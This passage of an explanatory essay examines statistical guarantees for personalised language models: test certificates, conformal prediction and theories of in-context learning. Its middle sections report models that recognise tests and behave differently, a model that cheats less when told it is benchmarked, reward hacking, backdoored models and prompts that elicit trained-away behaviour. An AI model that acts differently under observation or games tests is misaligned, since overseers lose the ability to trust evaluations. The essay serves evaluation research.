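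The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title because it assumes a tester who knows nothing about how real use differs from the tests. A tester who suspected that long histories matter could try a few. The theorem also shows only that such a model could exist, and Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. However, models in Gu's experiments chose worse responses as their contexts grew, which makes the tutor example fairly realistic.

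Srivastava's bound for testers who choose their own questions is far weaker. Here a hash function, which scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that no pattern is left to exploit, scatters the bad inputs among all the others. Any question, however cleverly chosen, then has the same probability e of being a bad one. The bound becomes

(eL/4) × (1 − me),

which is about 0.00002 with the same numbers, or roughly 5,000 times smaller. The scattering that defeats a clever tester also makes the bad inputs about as rare in use as in testing, so there is little average harm left to miss. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a careful tester would overlook a common failure.

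It matters more for a guarantee that covers every profile. If about 105 of the 1,048,576 profiles are bad and scattered in this way, a tester who tries 1,000 profiles has at most a 10% chance of finding a bad one, no matter how they choose which profiles to try.

Another of Srivastava's theorems concerns a model that someone has sabotaged so that it misbehaves under a condition that is hard to find in testing but common in use. The sabotage relies on a trapdoor one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards but impractical to reverse without a secret key. The model misbehaves only on inputs that require the key to produce, and in real use every input is of that kind. If such functions exist, as cryptographers believe but have not proved, no tester with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guess whether the model is safe. The theorem is relevant to a buyer who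 distrusts the supplier, but it has little bearing on a tutor that fails by accident.

### What a probe would add

A tester with white-box access could look for the hidden condition directly. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether some condition holds. Srivastava measures a probe's quality as γ (gamma), the share of cases with the condition that it classifies correctly, plus the same share for cases without the condition, minus one. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case has γ = 0.8, and a coin flip has γ = 0.

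The stated theorem is that a tester can estimate the average loss in real use to within a tolerance t, with failure probability η (eta), from

18/(γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

samples of real use and equally many test samples. For γ = 0.8 and five percentage points of tolerance at 95% confidence, that comes to about 62,000 of each. The number does not depend on e, which would be a large improvement over random testing.

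The published proof does not establish this, because one step is wrong. The step is meant to recover the loss under the hidden condition by correcting for the probe's mistakes. Suppose the condition holds in 10% of cases, the loss is 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, and the probe is 90% accurate whether or not it holds. The correction should return 1, but it returns 0.56. Weighting the average loss for each probe reading by how often that reading occurs fixes the error, but the number of test samples needed then grows as the condition gets rarer. This is to be expected, because with e = 0.0001 only about six of the 62,000 test samples would contain the condition.

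Even a repaired theorem would assume that the tester knows the probe's accuracy and has samples from real use. Measuring the accuracy requires examples where someone already knows whether the condition holds. Any other reason to trust the probe would depend on what researchers know about the mechanism. If the tester can grade the answers in real conversations, the probe is unnecessary, because grading about 740 conversations drawn at random would give the average loss to the same precision. The probe is useful mainly when the tester can run it on real conversations but can't grade the answers.

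### Models can recognise a test

The hidden condition may be that the model is not being tested. If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, the condition is almost never present in testing and almost always present in use. This is the worst case for Srivastava's tester, and there is now much evidence about it.

Many models carry information that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six open-weight models to detect this difference. At the best layer, the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, meaning that they would rank a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But information that a probe can find may not affect a model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers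 37 open models, also warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment. They found that this recognition changed how often the model misbehaved. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced the habit to a stretch of training aimed purely at capabilities. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model voiced such a suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. In tests of capabilities, the share stayed at zero.

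Telling a model that it is being watched can also have a large effect on its answers. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Manodeep Ray and colleagues gave ten models a rule that conflicted with some value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule at different rates depending on whether the prompt hinted that their answers might be monitored. The gap, averaged over 32 values, ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points. About a quarter of the variation depended on the combination of model and value, so a tester couldn't correct for the effect with a single adjustment per model.

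Other researchers have found much less. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that voiced awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, which fits the zero for o3. Tests of a tutor's reading level may therefore be less affected than tests of whether it would help with something dangerous.

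In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when tested, which would make the results too optimistic. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and naming the wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

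A week later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a model that did behave better. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

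Whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it would in real use seems to depend on the model and on what the prompt suggests about the test's purpose. A tester therefore can't treat a clean run as a guarantee that the model will behave at least as well in real use.

Developers don't always publish enough to estimate how test awareness affects a model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for its Mythos 5.2 model, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

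### Testing on real conversations

Tests are more representative, and harder to recognise as tests, if they come from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI builds such tests. The company takes real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, OpenAI counts the same things in real conversations to see how well the test predicted them.

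Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Signs of test awareness were about as rare in the simulations as in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, however, the predicted rate of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that respond differently. On average, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were usually better for rates that changed a lot.

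These forecasts are useful evidence about average behaviour, but not about any particular kind of user. Outside testers usually can't reproduce them because, as OpenAI points out, user conversations are private and companies generally can't share them. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and got weaker but still informative predictions.

### A certificate lapses when the model changes

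Test results apply to the system that produced them. The failure rate p in (1 − p)^n is for one combination of weights, system prompt, memory software and sampling settings. If the provider changes any of these, the old trials are not a sample of the new system's behaviour. Without an assumption about how large the change is, the new failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Part of the guarantee would still hold if the change in the model were limited. If the probability of every set of possible answers to a question changed by at most two percentage points, the failure rate could rise by at most two points. The same reasoning applies when the users change. Srivastava notes that if the population of questions shifts by at most some amount, the estimate of average loss gets worse by at most that amount times L. But a tester with closed access can't verify that the model's change stays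 within a limit in every context, for the same reason that they can't verify that untested profiles resemble tested ones.

Behaviour often changes substantially between versions. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, 11 became at least 1.5 times more or less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that the two GPT-6.2 models had become easier to talk out of their safety rules. The company then adjusted when they refuse. Some updates are improvements, and Fable 5.2's lower rate of cheating may be one, but a tester has to run new trials to find out. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence which established confidence in one generation "may no longer be sufficient for the next".

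After a model changes, renewing a guarantee that its average failure rate is below 1% takes another 299 clean trials. Renewing the guarantee for each of the million profiles takes another 313 million. Someone who runs an open-weight model can avoid retesting by keeping the same file and settings, but a customer with closed access depends on the provider to leave the model alone or announce each change. Repeating a stored set of questions will reveal many changes, but it can't prove that nothing changed. If an update affected only one question in 10,000, a set of 1,000 random questions would miss it about nine times out of ten.

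## Why does a guarantee on average not protect each user?

Counting a tutor's failures can show that it is good enough, but can't improve it if it isn't. *Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that make a model's answers vaguer or shorter until its failure rate falls to a chosen level. These methods work for any model, even one that nobody can explain, and may need only a few dozen graded examples. But the failure rate is an average over users, and statisticians have proved that no method can usefully guarantee that rate for each user without further assumptions.

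### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a program predicts each pupil's mark in a physics test, and the school wants a range that contains the real mark 95% of the time. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of conformal prediction, produces this range in four steps.

1. Collect a *calibration set* of cases that played no part in building the program and whose outcomes the school already knows. Here it is 99 pupils who have taken the test.
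2. Give each case a *score* for how wrong the program was, such as the distance between the predicted and the real mark.
3. Sort the scores and choose one as the *threshold*. For a 95% guarantee from 99 cases it is the 95th smallest, say 12 points.
4. For a new pupil, report the predicted mark plus or minus 12 points.

If the new pupil comes from the same population as the other 99, her error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all their errors. It has a 95% chance of ranking in the first 95, in which case the range contains her mark. In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed failure rate of α (alpha), the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If that position is greater than n, the range must be infinite to keep the guarantee, so a useful 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases.

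This argument doesn't depend on how the program works, though a bad program gets wide ranges. The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent random draws from a single population meet this condition.

### Deleting doubtful claims

It is less obvious how to widen a paragraph of text than a range. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does it by making the text less specific. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" allows more possible birthplaces than a statement that names the farm, and an empty answer allows every possibility. Deleting claims from an answer therefore has the same effect as widening a range.

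In their system, GPT-4 writes an answer and then splits it into separate claims. To measure its confidence in a claim, the system has GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counts how many of the new answers contain the claim. For the calibration answers, people check which claims are true. An answer's score is the highest confidence among its false claims, because deleting every claim at or below that level would have left only true ones.

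Suppose nine calibration answers have scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.21, 0.34, 0.40, 0.52, 0.63 and 0.88, where 0 means that the answer contained no false claims. A new answer makes four claims, with confidences of 0.95, 0.81, 0.58 and 0.30. The filter keeps the claims above the threshold. (These numbers are invented.)

| Guarantee | Position of the threshold | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8th of 9 | 0.63 | 2 of 4 |
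| 90% | 9th of 9 | 0.88 | 1 of 4 |
| 95% | 10th of 9 | none exists | 0 of 4 |

Mohri and Hashimoto prove that if the cases are exchangeable, the probability that the shortened answer contains no false claims is at least 1 − α. If turning the remaining claims back into prose neither adds nor removes a claim, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter deletes little more than it must for a given way of measuring confidence.

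They tested the filter on 50 biographies, 50 questions that people had typed into Google and 50 maths problems, and checked GPT-4's claims by hand. They split each set in half at random 1,000 times, chose the threshold on one half and measured the result on the other. On average, the results were very close to the target. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the filter removed around half the claims. For the Google questions, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. In maths, the rise was similar and the filter removed about a tenth.

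The measured rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because each half contained only 25 answers. The 1 − α in the theorem is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a school that calibrates once on a few answers may get a noticeably worse filter than it expected. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the theorem would still hold for a newer model, although the filter would delete a different amount.

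An answer can pass this test without being useful. An empty answer passes by definition, and Mohri and Hashimoto also let subjective claims pass. When they asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed several people with that name and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes and doesn't mention that there were others. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes guarantees that redefine correctness in this way, because they can still admit incomplete or misleading answers.

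Guaranteeing that an answer suits its user would be harder with this filter. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the approach from false claims to other faults, such as toxic content, provided that an empty answer counts as faultless and deleting a claim never makes an answer worse. Suitability meets neither condition. A twelve-year-old gains nothing from a blank reply, and an answer that keeps the formula but loses the explanation suits her less than the original.

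### What the average leaves out

Like the word list, the filter can meet a 95% target and still fail every twelve-year-old. This can happen if twelve-year-olds make up 4% of the pupils and the filter works for 99% of the others. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

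This can happen because everyone gets the same threshold. It is too low for subjects where the model is often confidently wrong, so false claims survive, and too high for easy subjects, so the filter deletes true claims unnecessarily. Cherian and colleagues applied Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to biographies that GPT-3.5 had written of people with Wikipedia pages. The filter's reliability varied with page views and was substantially lower for people who probably appear less often in the model's training data. A guarantee on average may likewise be less reliable for a user with an unusual profile.

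Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, found a similar gap in school maths. They had a small Llama model answer each problem five times, and used a single threshold to choose a set of answers that should include a correct one 95% of the time. Overall, the set included a correct answer 95.1% of the time, but when they divided the problems into five groups by difficulty, the rate in the worst group was 79.9%.

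### No method can cover every context

A per-context guarantee would hold for each user separately, but Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can provide a useful one for every possible population. In Barber and colleagues' version of the result, a method produces a range that contains the right value with a probability of at least 1 − α, whatever the population and for almost every individual case. The average width of this range must then be infinite for almost every case, except those that have some probability of recurring exactly.

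*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) explains that if people differ in continuous measurements, such as weight, a new person almost never matches anyone in the calibration set exactly. The set therefore contains no direct evidence of how outcomes vary for people exactly like her.

The same argument applies to deleting claims. Suppose a pupil's profile doesn't appear in the calibration set, and a second population is identical to hers except that everything the tutor tells pupils with almost exactly her profile is false. If such pupils are rare enough, a calibration set from either population would almost certainly look the same, so the filter has to treat her the same way in both. To keep a 95% guarantee for her in the second population, it must delete everything the tutor tells her at least 95% of the time. It will then delete everything about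 as often in the first population, even if the tutor's answers to her are perfect.

Barber and colleagues describe a method that satisfies the per-context guarantee. It returns every possible value 95% of the time and no value the other 5%. For any individual, the result contains the right value with a probability of exactly 95%, but it gives no information about what that value is.

Text isn't continuous, so the same context can in principle occur twice. With the twenty yes/no fields from the testing example, a developer could calibrate each of the million or so profiles separately, but this would take at least 19 graded answers per profile, or about 20 million in total. With only 19 answers for a profile, the answer with the worst false claim would set the threshold. Free-text profiles and chat histories hardly ever recur word for word, so the theorem describes those cases well in practice.

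Statisticians can avoid the impossibility by assuming that similar people have similar outcomes. With enough data, some methods then approach the right rate for each person. For a language model, graded answers alone can't confirm this kind of assumption about untested profiles.

### The price of covering every large group

A weaker guarantee might cover every group that makes up at least 10% of users, rather than every individual. Barber and colleagues show that a stricter overall guarantee is an easy way to achieve this. If the overall failure rate is at most 0.5%, then even if all the failures occur in one group with 10% of the users, that group's failure rate is at most 0.5% divided by 10%, which is 5%. A 99.5% guarantee overall therefore implies a 95% guarantee for every such group.

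Their main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the population, at least for numerical ranges based on continuous features. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is about 43% wider than a 95% range. Protecting groups as small as the 4% of pupils who are twelve would require an overall rate of 99.8%, and that range is about 58% wider than the 95% range.

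It is so hard to guarantee a low failure rate for every group because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of, such as the users for whom the model fails plus a few others. Suppose the model always fails for 5% of users and never for anyone else. Those users and another 5% form a group with a failure rate of 50%.

The claim filter needs at least 199 calibration answers to give a 99.5% guarantee. With exactly 199, the threshold is the highest score among them. A single false claim that the model made with great confidence would then determine how much the filter deletes from everyone's answers.

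### Guarantees for groups named in advance

A guarantee is much easier to provide if the developer defines the groups before calibrating. If the groups don't overlap, as with ages in years, the developer can calibrate each one separately. Twelve-year-olds, for example, get their own threshold, based on mistakes in answers to other twelve-year-olds. Each group needs enough graded answers of its own, which limits how finely a developer can divide the users.

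If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each one and give every person the strictest threshold among the groups they belong to. They also show that the list of groups can't become too rich. If, for almost any 2n + 2 people, it contains groups that pick out every possible subset of them, n calibration cases are too few to do better than the expensive method in the previous section. (This result uses a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, which covers all exchangeable data.)

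Cherian and colleagues instead use a form of regression to calculate a threshold from features of the question and answer. If the features record which groups a question belongs to, the guarantee holds for each group. In the Wikipedia experiment, this method was accurate regardless of how popular a person's page was. It kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

They also tried to make the filter delete less. On several thousand medical questions, with a 90% guarantee and Mohri and Hashimoto's confidence measure, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims. A better combination of confidence measures raised this to 39%, but the filter still deleted most of the claims.

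Their other remedy is to weaken the guarantee until at least about 70% of the claims can be kept, and to tell the user the resulting probability. For a question about how often someone needs a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee allowed nearly all of it to stay. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were free of errors. The method can also guarantee this match within each named group.

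A stated probability of 63% may be accurate, but it leaves a 37% chance that the medical advice contains a false claim, so it is closer to a forecast than to a safety guarantee. Also, GPT-3.5 labeled claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, many of which came from language models.

### Someone has to know which groups matter

Ye and colleagues let the threshold vary with the difficulty of the question, which they estimated from a second model's ratings of the answers. On school maths questions, with a 95% target, the success rate in the worst group rose from 79.9% to 88.5%. It didn't reach 95% because their theorem covers smooth weightings of difficulty, not the five separate groups they used to score the results. The method also reduced the number of answers returned per question from 4.73 to 2.35.

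However, a simple baseline that returned just one answer per question was correct 96.4% of the time overall and 86.5% in the worst group. The new method beat this baseline by two points, which is less than its results varied between runs.

Their experiment on trivia questions shows how much the result depends on the choice of features. The target was 70%, but a single threshold for everyone achieved only 49.3% in the worse of two groups. The features that the researchers chose raised this to 62.8%. Using only a measure of how much the model's answers to a question differed from one another lowered it to 45.1%, which is worse than using no features. The chosen features also defined the two groups used for scoring, so the comparison favours them.

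Ye and colleagues also offer a version with "PAC conditional coverage", but it doesn't protect individual users. "Conditional" refers to the calibration set. Under the theorem, most calibration sets will produce a system with the promised success rate, but that rate is still an average over all questions.

Even if a developer guarantees 95% good answers for each of many groups, some pupils can be left unprotected. Twenty yes/no fields give 40 groups based on one field and another 760 based on two. Suppose each field is an independent coin flip, and the tutor fails every pupil with one particular combination of eight fields. These pupils make up one in 256 of all pupils and at most one in 64 of any of the 800 groups, so all 800 guarantees could hold even though these pupils always get bad answers.

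A developer who knew that these eight fields interact inside the model would need to add only one group to the list. Without that knowledge, a developer would naturally choose groups that matter to people, such as those based on age, language or disability, but the model may respond to something else. In earlier experiments, irrelevant pronouns, a claim to be a safecracker and the length of the context all changed models' answers, and few developers would have listed these as groups to protect. A developer can search graded answers for features that predict failure, but can find only features that someone thought to record and that occur often enough in the data.

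Knowing the right groups may not be enough, because some models can't produce a good answer for the filter to select. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drew 20 answers to each question from five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. If none of the 20 is right, no threshold can help, so the share of calibration questions for which this happens gives a lower limit on the failure rate. If that share is 12%, for example, choosing among those answers can't guarantee a success rate above about 88%.

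On six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, guarantees generally failed if they were stricter than this limit and held otherwise. Drawing more answers lowered the limit, but with diminishing returns. By default, an answer counted as right if it scored at least 0.7 for similarity to a reference answer. This is a loose definition, because a sentence with the wrong dose of a drug can be very similar to one with the right dose.

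The limit that Li and colleagues describe is an average. A model might be able to answer 88% of all pupils' questions suitably, but none of those from pupils with a particular disability. Calculating the limit for each group would reveal this only if someone had already identified the group.

### Memory makes the calibration out of date

All these guarantees, including those for named groups, assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Personalisation tends to break this assumption even if the model and its users stay the same. An AI tutor may start in September with no information about its pupils, but by spring its context contains months of remarks, summaries and its own earlier answers. A threshold based on the mistakes it made in September may then be wrong.

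Using the filter also changes the population it was calibrated for. Suppose the developer calibrates it on conversations with an unfiltered tutor. Once the filter is running, pupils see shorter answers and ask different follow-up questions, and the memory software stores different text.

Repeated questions from the same pupils can also mislead a developer. A thousand graded answers may come from only 25 pupils, and each pupil's questions and profile resemble that pupil's earlier ones far more than they resemble another pupil's. An answer for a new pupil therefore isn't exchangeable with the thousand. Using one answer from each of many pupils would avoid this, but the developer would have to recruit many more pupils.

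*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured the effect of context in systems where several language models receive one another's answers. When all the other models gave the same wrong answer, a guarantee meant to hold 90% of the time held only 74% of the time, although the question hadn't changed. An AI tutor whose memory contains a pupil's repeated misconceptions might be vulnerable in a similar way, but the experiments didn't test this.

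Smaller technical changes can matter too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight small models on four datasets. It found that tests run at the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable a system would be after a change in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, or in the numerical precision of the stored weights. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that the claim filter was unreliable when it was calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and then applied to claims from a small Qwen model.

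Reweighting the calibration cases can help if a developer knows how the population will change. Suppose 10% of the calibration answers came from pupils with long histories, and the developer expects 50% in spring. Each of those answers then counts five times as much as before, and each of the others a little over half as much. Cherian and colleagues' method can provide guarantees for changes of this kind specified beforehand, but they say other kinds will require further research.

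Reweighting works only if the calibration set includes enough of the cases that need more weight. With 200 graded answers, the 20 from pupils with long histories would carry half the total weight. If the set had no answers from such pupils, reweighting could not help. Reweighting by the questions alone would not have helped against the misleading answers in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, because the questions had not changed.

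*Online* conformal prediction adjusts as new cases arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) are about this method. A simple version for the claim filter needs no assumption about how the cases arise. The threshold starts between 0 and 1. After each answer with a false claim, the software raises the threshold by 0.95 × g, where g is a step size the developer chooses. After each answer without a false claim, the software lowers it by 0.05 × g, but never below 0.

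Once the threshold reaches 1, the filter deletes everything and no false claim can get through, so the threshold can never exceed 1 + 0.95g. If F of the first T answers contain a false claim, the rises and falls add up to at least g × (F − 0.05T). It follows that

F ≤ 0.05T + 0.95 + 1/g.

With g = 0.05, at most 5.2% of 10,000 answers can contain a false claim, however much the pupils, their memories or the model change.

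A developer could run this procedure separately for each pupil. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule that out, because the guarantee concerns the average over a pupil's own questions and uses grades of the answers she received. But the guarantee only becomes useful after many questions. Students in the study by Jain and colleagues asked an average of 90 questions in two weeks. For a pupil who asks that many, the formula allows 25 answers with false claims, or 28%. A larger step size tightens the limit, but makes the filter swing between deleting almost nothing and deleting almost everything.

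The procedure also needs someone to grade every answer, and a pupil who is still learning physics usually can't tell which claims are false. If the software used her approval as the grade, the procedure would limit how often she disliked an answer. A tutor could meet that limit by agreeing with her that heavy objects fall faster.

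## What do theories of in-context learning promise?

Testing and calibration support guarantees only about contexts that resemble those already graded. A theory of how context changes a model's answers could also cover contexts nobody has tried. Several groups have proved theorems of this kind about in-context learning, most of which start from one of two assumptions. One is that the context indicates which of many familiar kinds of text the model should continue. The other is that training has given the model a general procedure for learning from examples, which it runs on whatever the context contains.

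### A blend of sources

Suppose a model learned physics from a library of 10% children's books and 90% university textbooks. Without any earlier context, its probability for the next word is the average of the two sources' probabilities, weighted by those shares. If "push" follows "A force is a" 40% of the time in the children's books and 10% of the time in the textbooks, the model gives "push" a probability of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%.

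If we now add a sentence to the context that is four times as probable in a children's book as in a textbook, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence) multiplies the odds of a children's book by four, from 1:9 to 4:9. The share of the children's books rises to 4/13, or 31%, and the probability of "push" rises to 19%. A second sentence of the same kind raises the probability of "push" to 29%.

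For any two sources and any text, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P₁(text) / P₂(text),

where P₁(text) is the probability that source 1 would produce the text. If the text consists of k independent examples, the last factor is a product of k ratios, so its logarithm is a sum of k terms. Let d be the average of that logarithm for a single example from source 1. Statisticians call d the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. After k examples the logarithm of the odds has risen by about kd, so the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(kd).

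Because this growth is exponential, a few examples can make a rare task the most probable one. The table shows a task with a starting share of 0.001 and d = 0.5.

| Examples in the context | 0 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the intended task | 0.1% | 1.2% | 13% | 52% | 96% | 99.97% |

The formula works equally well for a source that the developer would rather keep out of the answers.

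### Enough examples single out the task

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a theorem for the useful half of this. They assume that each training text comes from one task on a list and that the text doesn't label the task. A user then writes k examples of one task, separated by line breaks, and adds a new question. Ordinary training text rarely consists of unrelated examples placed end to end, and the researchers wanted partly to explain why such a prompt works anyway.

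For every task on the list, every tolerance ε and every failure probability δ, the theorem gives a sufficient number of training texts and of examples. With at least that many of each, the model's error rate on new questions is within ε of the lowest rate any method could achieve on the task, with probability at least 1 − δ. The numbers grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink. According to Wies and colleagues, an earlier result by Xie and colleagues (2022) covered only the limit of infinitely many examples and a narrower class of sources.

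This guarantee applies to each task separately, so good results on common tasks can't offset failures on a rare one. The error rate is still an average over the task's questions, and δ allows for an unlucky choice of examples, which can matter a lot. In the table, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.5 per example on average, but some examples raise it more than others. If the rise per example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, only about half of users will have brought their task to a share of one half after 14 examples. It takes about 33 examples for 95% of users to reach that share.

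The central lemma also holds if someone randomly flips the labels in the examples. Suppose a user shows the model ten film reviews, each marked positive or negative by a coin toss. The model can identify the task as judging film reviews from the reviews alone, and it then judges the next one as it learned to in training. Wies and colleagues cite experiments in which random labels barely reduced performance, and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it.

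That is reassuring for a user who makes mistakes, but less so for one with unusual tastes. If somebody's idea of a comforting film doesn't match any task on the list, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it, however many examples the user gives. Wies and colleagues acknowledge evidence that models can learn tasks absent from their training text, and leave open whether their theorem can be extended to such tasks.

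### What the theorem assumes

For every possible context, the model's next-token probabilities must be close to those of the process that produced its training text. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) calls this a strong assumption that remains difficult to verify. It also includes unusual contexts, for which training provides the least evidence.

Another assumption is that, within any one task, the text before a line break can change the probability of the text after it only by a factor between c and 1/c, for some constant c of at most 1. The main theorem requires the best answer to every question to be more probable than any other answer by at least 4 × (1 − c²). If the two pieces of text are independent, c is 1 and the required lead is zero. At c = 0.9, the best answer must lead by 76 percentage points. Below about 0.87, the required lead exceeds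 100 points, so no task can meet it. The theorem therefore applies only if the text before a line break never makes the text after it more than about 15% more probable.

Once a paragraph has introduced a pupil named Ottoline, her name becomes far more than 15% more probable in the next one. Consecutive paragraphs can therefore be highly dependent, although Wies and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that they are not. Treating "texts about Ottoline" as a separate task would account for the dependence, but the list of tasks would then need one for every name, allergy and half-finished project that a profile might mention. The theorem also requires each task to make up some minimum share of the training text. If that minimum is one in a million, there can be at most a million tasks.

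The tasks must also be very easy to tell apart. The lemma requires d to exceed 8 × ln(1/(c × c₂)), where c₂ is a lower limit on the probability of every token in every context. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, c₂ must be below 1/50,000, so d must be above 86. A typical example then has to favour the intended task over each rival by a factor of more than 10^37. (The main theorem prints this condition without the 8, but its proof relies on the lemma, which includes it.)

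An example can be a long passage, so a physics lesson and a recipe might differ by that much, but two styles of explanation for twelve-year-olds probably don't. The table's value of 0.5 illustrates Bayes' rule but is far outside what Wies and colleagues proved. Their theorem is a good explanation of how a prompt unlike the training text could work at all, though a developer couldn't use it to tell a school how many examples its tutor needs.

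### Any persistent bad behaviour can be brought out

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) applied the same reasoning to behaviour that a developer has tried to train away. Their mixture describes the model's output instead of its training text, so they don't have to assume that training succeeded. They split the output distribution into a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and call the badly behaved part's share α. They measure behaviour by scoring each sentence from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) for some quality, such as politeness, and averaging the scores.

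Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The badly behaved part has a share α greater than zero.
- Each further sentence from that part distinguishes it from the well-behaved part by more than some amount β on average, however much of it has come before. (β plays the role of d.)
- Its average score is no higher than some negative number γ.

Under these conditions, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ or as close to it as an attacker likes. With a smaller share, the attacker needs a longer prompt, but the attack is still possible. In the simple calculation from Bayes' rule, reaching even odds takes about ln(1/α)/β sentences.

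| Starting share of the bad part | Sentences at β = 0.5 | Sentences at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 14 | 7 |
| One in a million | 28 | 14 |
| One in a billion | 42 | 21 |
| One in a trillion | 56 | 28 |

At β = 0.5, ten more sentences raise the probability of the bad part from 50% to over 99%. If training halves the bad part's share, the attacker needs fewer than two extra sentences to make up for it. Even if the share were 10^−1000, the attacker would need only about 4,600 sentences. At 20 tokens each, that is about 92,000 tokens, well below the 256,000 that Gu used to test personalisation.

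Reducing β would help much more, since the length is inversely proportional to it. However, Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, may increase β. This method uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the model, and it seemed to make undesired behaviour more distinguishable. If such training reduced the share from one in a million to one in a billion but doubled β from 0.5 to 1, the attacker would need 21 sentences instead of 28. The model would misbehave less often in ordinary use but be easier to prompt into misbehaving. Wolf and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

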